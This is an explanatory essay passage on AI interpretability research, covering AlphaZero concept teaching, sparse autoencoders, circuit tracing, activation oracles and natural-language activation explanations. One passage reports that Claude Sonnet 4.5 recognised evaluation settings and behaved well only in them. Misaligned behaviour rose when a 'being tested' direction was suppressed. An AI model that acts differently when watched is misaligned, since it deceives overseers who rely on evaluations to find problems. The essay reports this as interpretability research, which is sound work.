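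William Lotter reported in 2024 that the technical settings used to take and process chest x-rays affect networks' predictions of race in two widely used datasets. Gichoya and colleagues had trained networks on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital, and the networks still predicted race well. But settings can vary between patients even on the same machine. Lotter found that correcting for such differences also reduced a known bias, in which networks missed disease more often in some groups of patients. His explanation is partial, but it uses concepts that every radiographer knows and that researchers had not tested in this way before.

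### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess provides a better test, because people have tried to learn concepts from a chess program. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations, so its concepts largely overlap with ours.

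Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts outside the overlap. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that when the search prefers one continuation to another, some concept accounts for the preference, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. To find v, they solved

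minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t steps into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those t steps into a rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries, and minimising it makes most of them zero. (In practice the inequality needs a margin, because a v made up entirely of zeros also satisfies it.) For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

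This produces a large number of candidates, many of which are familiar or apply to only one position. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes two filters.

The filter for teachability used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. On positions that illustrated the concept, this student chose the same move as the full AlphaZero less than 20% of the time. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared its results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

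The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. It kept a concept only if directions typical of AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than directions typical of human games. This removed 27.1% of the candidates left by the earlier filter. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters then took part, three of them rated above 2700. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally tried a new set based on the same concepts. The percentages in the preprint correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

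| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop that will have to retreat, because the attack provokes a pawn move that weakens the opponent's position. In one continuation, this makes it worth giving up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the square it would retreat to. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the attack "clever" and explained why it worked. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

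These results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The fourth player improved by a single puzzle, and the first accounts for almost half of the total gain. Nobody took both tests without the lesson in between, so the second set may have been easier. A solution counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, so players might have improved by learning that AlphaZero often plays slow, surprising moves, without learning any particular concept.

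It is also unclear how new the concepts were. Schut and colleagues count new ways of using existing knowledge as knowledge that only the machine has. They acknowledge that players already knew about provoking weaknesses with a bishop, and that the novelty may lie in the queen sacrifice that follows. This example looks more like a new combination of human concepts than something outside human thought.

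The preprint's abstract describes the knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The grandmasters saw only a few concepts, and the filters had already removed nearly all the candidates. The candidates that failed the teachability test may have been noise, but some may have been real concepts that even the student network could not learn.

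One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space and active pieces. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson, but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues think the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples. With only four examples, the failure is very weak evidence of what people could learn in a year.

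### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names for them. According to Schut and colleagues, the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They tried to label one, roughly, as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ, and they propose inventing new words to address it. These words could refer to machine concepts that people need to learn, or to human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to carry precise information.

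In their demonstrations, they add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. One such word lets users control the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied.

Length and variety are human concepts, though, so these demonstrations show people teaching a machine. They don't show that a new word helps people learn an alien concept from a machine. A name would help researchers study a puzzling feature. If they called it "glorp", they could collect examples, argue about borderline cases and notice when it turned up in another model. They might eventually work out what it is, but they could also use the word for years while knowing only that glorp is whatever activates the feature.

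### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that, like the tank network, succeed by using cues that fail outside the training data. Boge (2024) describes the opposite case in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. A network might rely on properties that hold throughout the data and are very useful for prediction, but that people can recognise only with difficulty or not at all. Scientists would then have excellent predictions without the concepts to understand why those predictions succeed. The missing concepts would make this form of what-opacity especially hard to remove.

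AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that prediction can improve faster than understanding. In a 2020 competition, its predictions were as accurate as experiments in about two thirds of the test cases. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that the system had improved prediction but had not directly increased people's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

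Boge thinks present networks have "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts in the full sense. These are internal structures that function as a concept on a particular task but lack its connections to other concepts. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because a machine without real concepts would be a poor teacher. That part of his argument depends on how well machines can explain what they have found.

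He illustrates the difficulty with SciNet, a network that predicted the motion of a damped pendulum. All the information it used about the pendulum had to pass through three units. After training, one unit tracked the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third was barely active. The first two units thus matched the quantities that physicists use, but researchers could recognise this only because they already knew which quantities to plot against the units' activity. If the right quantities had been as strange as those of quantum mechanics were in 1920, no one could have made sense of the same plots.

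Boge calls the problem contingent, because nothing about neural networks forces them to succeed in this way. It also need not be permanent. He mentions the Rydberg formula, which gave the positions of lines in the spectrum of light from atoms. The formula worked for decades before Niels Bohr's model of the atom provided concepts that explained it. Bohr said the formula had a major influence on his thinking.

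Some people see stronger evidence of alien concepts in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In one case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the network classified it as a gibbon with more confidence than it had classified the original as a panda. Boge thinks alien concepts are a far-fetched explanation. If a police officer failed to recognise a wanted man who was wearing a little make-up, we would not conclude that the officer had an alien concept of faces.

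However, Boge also cites Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that networks fail in this way because they use patterns that predict well on new data. These patterns are fragile only by a human standard of what makes two images similar. If so, the officer is a misleading comparison, because the network is responding to something real. People might still be able to understand these patterns by measuring them, even though they can't see them.

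### Could anyone show that a concept is out of reach?

When researchers can't say what a feature stands for, the concept may merely lack a name. People would then understand it as soon as someone pointed it out, as happened with discrete logarithms in the multiplication network. Or it may be hard, like much of quantum mechanics, and take years of study and good teaching. Or it may be beyond any human's understanding. In all three cases, researchers at first can't see what the inputs that activate the feature have in common or predict which new input will activate it.

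A concept that people fail to learn may only be hard, not out of reach. Showing that it is out of reach would require ruling out every possible way of teaching it, including those nobody has thought of. So no number of failures could strictly refute Deutsch's view, though one person learning a particular concept could refute McGinn's view as applied to it.

Failure to understand a concept could still be evidence that humans cannot learn it. People are confident that monkeys will never understand prime numbers, partly because lessons have failed but also because people have the concept themselves. They know that it is compact and that a child can learn it from a short explanation, and they can see that the monkeys' mistakes don't gradually decrease. Nobody can compare human minds with a superior mind in this way, but AI systems might make a similar comparison possible.

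A concept would probably be out of human reach if networks of many different designs could learn it from a hundred examples, but thousands of people who studied it for years, with different teachers and whatever tools they liked, never did better than chance on new examples. The networks' success would suggest that the concept is compact and isn't peculiar to one machine. If a few people succeeded, or if everyone improved slowly, "hard" would be a better description. If the networks needed millions of examples too, the amount of detail alone might explain the human failures.

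The chess study is a partial version of such an experiment, since a network and grandmasters tried to learn the same kind of concept from examples. But the conditions were far from equal, because the student network went through its training positions 50 times, while each grandmaster saw four worked examples of each concept.

The test would also have to measure more than recognition. A person with a laptop could run a probe that detects when the feature is active and get every answer right without understanding the concept. She would need to show that she could use the concept herself, for example by predicting what would happen if the feature were absent or by applying it to a problem the network had never faced. The question of how much help from the laptop to allow is the same one Teller raised about mathematicians who check a proof by computer.

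Neither the x-ray networks nor AlphaZero has yet produced a concept that comes close to meeting these conditions. The x-ray networks may not rely on any single concept, and no one else is reported to have been taught the chess concept that the grandmaster failed to learn.

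## How much of a language model current techniques explain

Researchers have tried to measure how much of a language model they can already explain, mainly by using sparse autoencoders and tools derived from them. The answer depends heavily on what counts as explained, and none of the four arguments for permanent opacity supplies it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of activations for every token, often a few thousand numbers long. A sparse autoencoder takes one such vector, x, and rebuilds it in two steps:

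hidden(x) = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Sae(x) = W_dec hidden(x) + b_dec

The first step computes how active each feature on the autoencoder's list is, and the function σ sets most of these values to zero. One common design keeps only the k largest. The second step multiplies the direction of each active feature by its activity and adds up the results.

To train the autoencoder, researchers collect activation vectors while the model reads ordinary text. They then adjust the weights W and biases b to reduce

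‖x − Sae(x)‖² + S(hidden(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes using many features at once. The keep-the-largest design doesn't need this penalty because k is fixed. People or another language model then try to work out what each feature means from the passages that activate it.

One of the two usual measures of what the autoencoder misses is the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose that the activation vectors average zero, that one of them is (3, 1), and that the autoencoder can only output multiples of (1, 0). Its closest reconstruction is (3, 0). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of the original is 10, so 10% of this vector is unexplained. Researchers add up the squared errors over many vectors and divide by the sum of the squared lengths.

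The other measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace the real vector with the rebuilt one. They often report it as the share of the damage from deleting the vector that the rebuilt one avoids. In an invented example, the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 8.0 when the vector is deleted, and is 2.3 with the rebuilt vector, so the autoencoder has recovered 5.7 of the 6.0 points, or 95%. That percentage makes the result sound better than it is, because with the usual logarithmic loss, a rise of 0.3 means that the model typically gives the right token about a quarter less probability than before.

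Neither measure tests whether anyone understands the features, or even whether they are the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on synthetic data built from known features. Three of the designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This can happen when a few features account for most of the variance. The low figure may not carry over to real models, but it shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

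### Dark matter

Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that as autoencoders get larger, their error seems to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark asked what the remaining error consists of. They used openly available models of moderate size, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

They looked for a single matrix that predicts the error from the original vector. In the miniature example this is easy, because the autoencoder has no feature for the second coordinate and the error is always that coordinate. Missing features tend to produce errors that a matrix can predict, so this part of the error may consist largely of features the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. The part that depends on the vector in a more complicated way is more worrying, because adding features might not reduce it.

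About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The predictable part shrank as the autoencoders got larger with the number of active features held fixed. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across autoencoders whose sizes differed by orders of magnitude. It fell somewhat in other layers, but there were too few autoencoders to be sure. The unpredictable part also fell when more features could be active at once, which makes the description of each token longer. Large autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as small ones.

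The unpredictable part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put either part of the error back into the model, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also tried to remove the unpredictable part. A better method of choosing which features to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. The outputs of autoencoders at earlier points in the model accounted for 4–14% of the unpredictable part. A new autoencoder trained on the unpredictable error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable error, and its features were harder to interpret.

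This is evidence of a limit on one form of explanation, the sum of a few fixed directions. A model may represent some things in another form. For example, the addition networks placed numbers on circles, and researchers have found circles inside language models too. Engels and colleagues assumed that the constant would stay the same for autoencoders larger than any they tested. They concluded that making autoencoders bigger may not be the best way to explain more of a model.

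### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced a method for tracing these connections. They built a "replacement model", in which a relative of the sparse autoencoder stands in for the MLP layers. Each feature in this substitute takes input from the model's activity at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained the substitute to match the original MLP outputs while keeping few features active. They left the attention layers, which move information between tokens, unchanged.

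In tests on a small research model with 18 layers, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The tests excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

To study a single prompt, they therefore patch the replacement by adding error nodes, which supply the exact difference between the real activity and the replacement's version of it, and by fixing the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. These changes force the replacement to give exactly the original output. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Error nodes also contribute, but the graph doesn't explain where their activity comes from. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, about 61% of the influence on the answer came from the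 words of the prompt and the rest from error nodes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

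The graph describes the patched copy, so the researchers had to test its explanation on Haiku itself. They pushed the Dallas features below zero, which weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

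The swap is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to answer Sacramento. Other parts of the validation are weaker. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once, and they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The intervention method also guaranteed that some of the effects on other features would agree with the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues put more weight on the changes in the model's answers.

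The method also found evidence that Haiku plans rhymes in advance, which many people did not expect of a system that produces one token at a time. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features there and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

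### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and they add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. People therefore greatly overstate the result when they take it to mean, as they sometimes do, that Anthropic can explain a quarter of the model. In the notation R(A, T, E, S), the researchers removed some questions of the form "roughly which steps led to this word?" at a fairly undemanding standard E.

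Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed and so can't explain them. Given a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this behaviour in much smaller models, so in this respect the new method was a step back. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph showed the model copying the letter B but not how it had picked out the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and to include them in the graphs.

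Error nodes are a harder problem. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. They think the replacement model did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training data. This is a drawback for auditors, who care a good deal about unusual inputs.

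The labels people give features can also be wrong. Researchers can check labels unusually strictly in arithmetic, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. For 36 + 59, Haiku computed the approximate size of the answer along one path and its last digit along another. One feature on the second path was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers had labeled it, based on ordinary text, as a feature for sums that end in 5. They admit making many such mistakes and expect the problem to be worse for subjects such as refusal, where nobody can test every case.

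They also measured faithfulness more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. But when they made the same change in the patched copy and in the original, the results diverged from layer to layer, so the copy's predictions were reasonable a few layers later but much worse after many. This resembles the problem with compact proofs, where small errors in one layer grow in the next.

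Other groups can now check this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tools for openly available models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, publishes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

### The words a model is ready to say

A more recent technique identifies which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to produce, rather than tracing the steps of its computation. Anthropic published it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of the results concern Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model than Haiku 3.5, and the researchers confirmed the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

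They call the technique the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ it uses one matrix,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activation vector at that layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The matrix records how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the end of the computation, averaged over a thousand prompts. The averaging matters because it removes whatever is peculiar to one context. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ, and then applying the model's own final step, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

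In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the output.

To measure how much of the model the lens covers, the researchers rebuilt activation vectors from a few lens directions, much as an autoencoder does with its features. They call the part that can be rebuilt this way the J-space. About 25 directions were meaningfully active at a time, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. By that measure, the lens leaves out at least nine tenths of the model's activity.

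But variance is a poor guide to importance. The part of a concept's representation inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers used that part to replace an item the model had silently chosen, for example swapping soccer for rugby, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong intervention using the rest of the representation did so in 5%. Removing the most active lens directions also ruined the model's answers to two-step questions like the one about Dallas, but hardly affected its ability to judge sentiment or answer multiple-choice questions.

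So the tenth that researchers can read with the lens matters a lot for deliberate reasoning, but the model does much of its other work without it. The researchers report that the autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, some of which people may understand well by other means.

The readable tenth isn't fully explained either. If "nine" appears in the lens, we can infer that the model has squared 3, but not how. The lens can also only show words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, though an extension handles some longer phrases. If a model used a concept that no human language has a word for, the lens would at best show some vaguely related words.

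### The case for settling for less

Researchers at Google DeepMind lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that an ordinary linear probe was better at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data, and used less compute. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder features with simple alternatives on a range of tasks, including spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but the simple methods could achieve similar results. According to a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, better reconstruction may not mean better performance on tasks that people care about.

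These results concern usefulness rather than explanation. A probe that detects harmful intent shows that the information is present, but very little about what the model does with it. Still, if autoencoder features were the variables the model uses, we would expect a detector built from them to work better on new kinds of prompt. The DeepMind team expected this, but it mostly turned out to be false.

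The team went further in December 2025, when it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works. It would now pick concrete safety problems, start with the simplest method, and judge its progress by tests with a clear result. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, so the change of mind carries some weight.

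The team gave several reasons. The error of autoencoders and similar methods "shows no signs of going away". When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment's results misleading. Models have also become harder to explain because they now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many turns.

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity that represented being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The method worked even though the researchers understood very little of what was going on inside the model.

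It is a persuasive example of what partial understanding can do, but it is weak evidence about whether fuller understanding is possible. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and investment, and it doesn't want that work to stop. The team still considers autoencoders a good way to discover things nobody thought to look for.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the demand for results within about ten years, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before they had the theories. But the same is true of many people whose research led nowhere. I think a better reply is that the failures mostly involve one family of tools.

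 A different way of dividing up a network, or a different kind of network, might not have the same faults.

### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI has tried changing the network so that each unit has only a few connections. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every unit in one layer affects nearly every unit in the next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and colleagues, describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero.

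Having fewer connections makes a unit's activity easier to trace. Suppose a network has 1,000 units per layer. If the layers are fully connected, tracing one unit's activity back through three layers involves about two million connections. If each unit takes input from only ten others, it involves at most 1,110 (10 + 100 + 1,000). Such a network also has too few connections to spread one simple computation over hundreds of units.

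Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they pruned away as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuits left in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those left in the ordinary models. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, so the comparison is between the smallest circuits that pruning could find. Some of the difference may arise because pruning works better on sparse models, though being easier to prune would also be an advantage.

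*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. In the loan network, by contrast, nobody could say what the weight on income meant by itself.

Forcing weights to zero makes a model of a given size less capable, so matching an ordinary model takes more resources. All of these experiments used small models. The DeepMind team sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become efficient enough to compete with frontier models.

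A sparse model trained from scratch is a new system that does a similar job to the ordinary model, so it doesn't explain any existing system. Its circuits may be as different from the ordinary model's as the Pizza algorithm is from the Clock. If a company used the sparse model instead, it might have fewer unexplained questions about its products, but only because it had changed the stock of systems S. That could be a perfectly good solution for a bank that can choose its loan model, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a model already in use.

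Gao and colleagues partly address this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. Linear maps, called bridges, translate between the two models at each stage. Training requires the text predictions to stay good even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. A circuit in the sparse model then serves as a hypothesis about the ordinary model. Researchers can test it by changing something in the sparse model and using a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary one.

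That comes closer to an explanation, but good predictions from a mixture of layers show only that the layers can replace each other, and they might still work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues face the same difficulty with their replacement model. In both cases, evidence of how the original works inside has to come from interventions on it.

### Is the unexplained part shrinking?

The share of an unchanging model that current techniques can explain is almost certainly growing. Before 2025, nobody could have traced in this much detail how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, and later work on attention filled part of a known gap. Larger replacement models also made smaller errors. Engels and colleagues found a roughly constant error, which suggests that enlarging these models may eventually stop helping, but other ways of improving remain open.

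Models don't stay the same, though, and there seems to be no series of identical measurements on successive frontier models that would show a trend. The nearest thing is a comparison within *Circuit Tracing*, which gives figures for the largest replacement trained on each of two models:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features available | 10 million | 30 million |
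| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement model built for Haiku had three times as many features as the one built for the smaller model and used more of them at once, but its error was nearly twice as large. More funding might close this gap, unless the effort required grows faster than model size.

The newer figures can't settle this because they measure something else. The 10% of variance in Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the 78% that the replacement captured in Haiku, and the quarter of prompts aren't comparable with one another. The strongest results about complete mechanisms still come from toy networks and small sparse models, while work on commercial models has produced partial accounts of selected behaviour.

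Researchers also now ask about longer stretches of behaviour. An attribution graph explains a model's choice of one token. An AI agent working on a software problem may produce many thousands of tokens, and its behaviour may depend on several of them. If a decision depended on just three tokens, and researchers had an independent one-in-four chance of getting a satisfying graph for each, they would get all three in about one case in 64.

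## When AI systems do the explaining

An attribution graph takes people a lot of work for each prompt, so explaining thousands of tokens this way by hand is impractical. Other AI systems could do this work instead. Since opacity is relative to the agent, a system with more speed, memory or concepts than a person may be able to explain things that no person could explain alone.

How much people gain from using AI to explain a machine-learning system depends on whether they can follow the explanation. An AI system may produce an explanation that people can follow once they see it, or one that only machines can follow. The system being explained may also explain itself, as language models seem to do when they write out their reasoning.

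### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

In 2023, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much weaker model, for OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. First, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, an explainer model reads some text along with a neuron's activity on each token and proposes a short description of what activates the neuron. A language model that sees only the description then predicts the neuron's activity on each token. Finally, a program scores the description by how well the predictions match the real activity.

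Here is an invented neuron with two candidate descriptions:

| | snow | rain | ski | road | lamp | Correlation with real activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "weather" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Predicted from "weather and winter sports" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

OpenAI raised the scores of its neuron descriptions by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the descriptions. More capable explainers also got higher scores, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting.

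A high score shows only that the description picks out the right inputs. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the score would be the same. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues therefore tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted OpenAI's description of it, and whether changing its activity had the effect the description implied. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activity had little or none of the implied effect.

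### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers ordinary questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models by giving a copy of each model extra training. The prompt to the oracle contains a question and a placeholder token. After the second layer, the researchers add the activation vector v to the oracle's own activity h at the placeholder:

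h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps the direction of v and discards its length, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as h, the vector already there. To learn what such vectors mean, the oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words just before or after a passage.

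An oracle may merely reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of the text would, and this is the hardest possibility to rule out. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used models with secrets that were not in the text. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model had learned facts about fictional people in training, and the oracles had to state those facts using activations from a prompt that contained only a name. They answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

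These are real gains, but an auditor could hardly rely on answers that are usually wrong. The oracles also answer when they have little information, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved the training and raised the overall score on its benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The improved oracles were less vague but still often made things up.

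Asking the same question several times helps filter out wrong answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues started with an oracle that was right 46.6% of the time. They took ten answers to each question and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, with 94.3% of the answers correct. Out of 1,000 questions, the auditor would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. However, this method leaves most questions unanswered and can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

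Even a correct answer explains rather little. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up mechanistic understanding for convenience. An oracle may reveal that a model's secret word is "moon", but not how the model uses that word to choose its hints.

### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for the inside of a network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English. Another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the vector from the English alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error. In three Claude models,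 the rebuilt vectors captured 60–80% of the variance. This objective doesn't require the English to be true, or even readable. It stays readable because the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries of the text before each activation, and then penalise it for drifting too far from that style.

The method has led people to explanations they could check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested one. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so people can accept the explanation without trusting the verbaliser.

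Most of what the verbalisers produce is much less reliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each autoencoder, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. Yet another language model that read only the descriptions could pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In the paper's own training runs, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. Both groups checked claims about the text because there is no ground truth for claims about the model's internal state.

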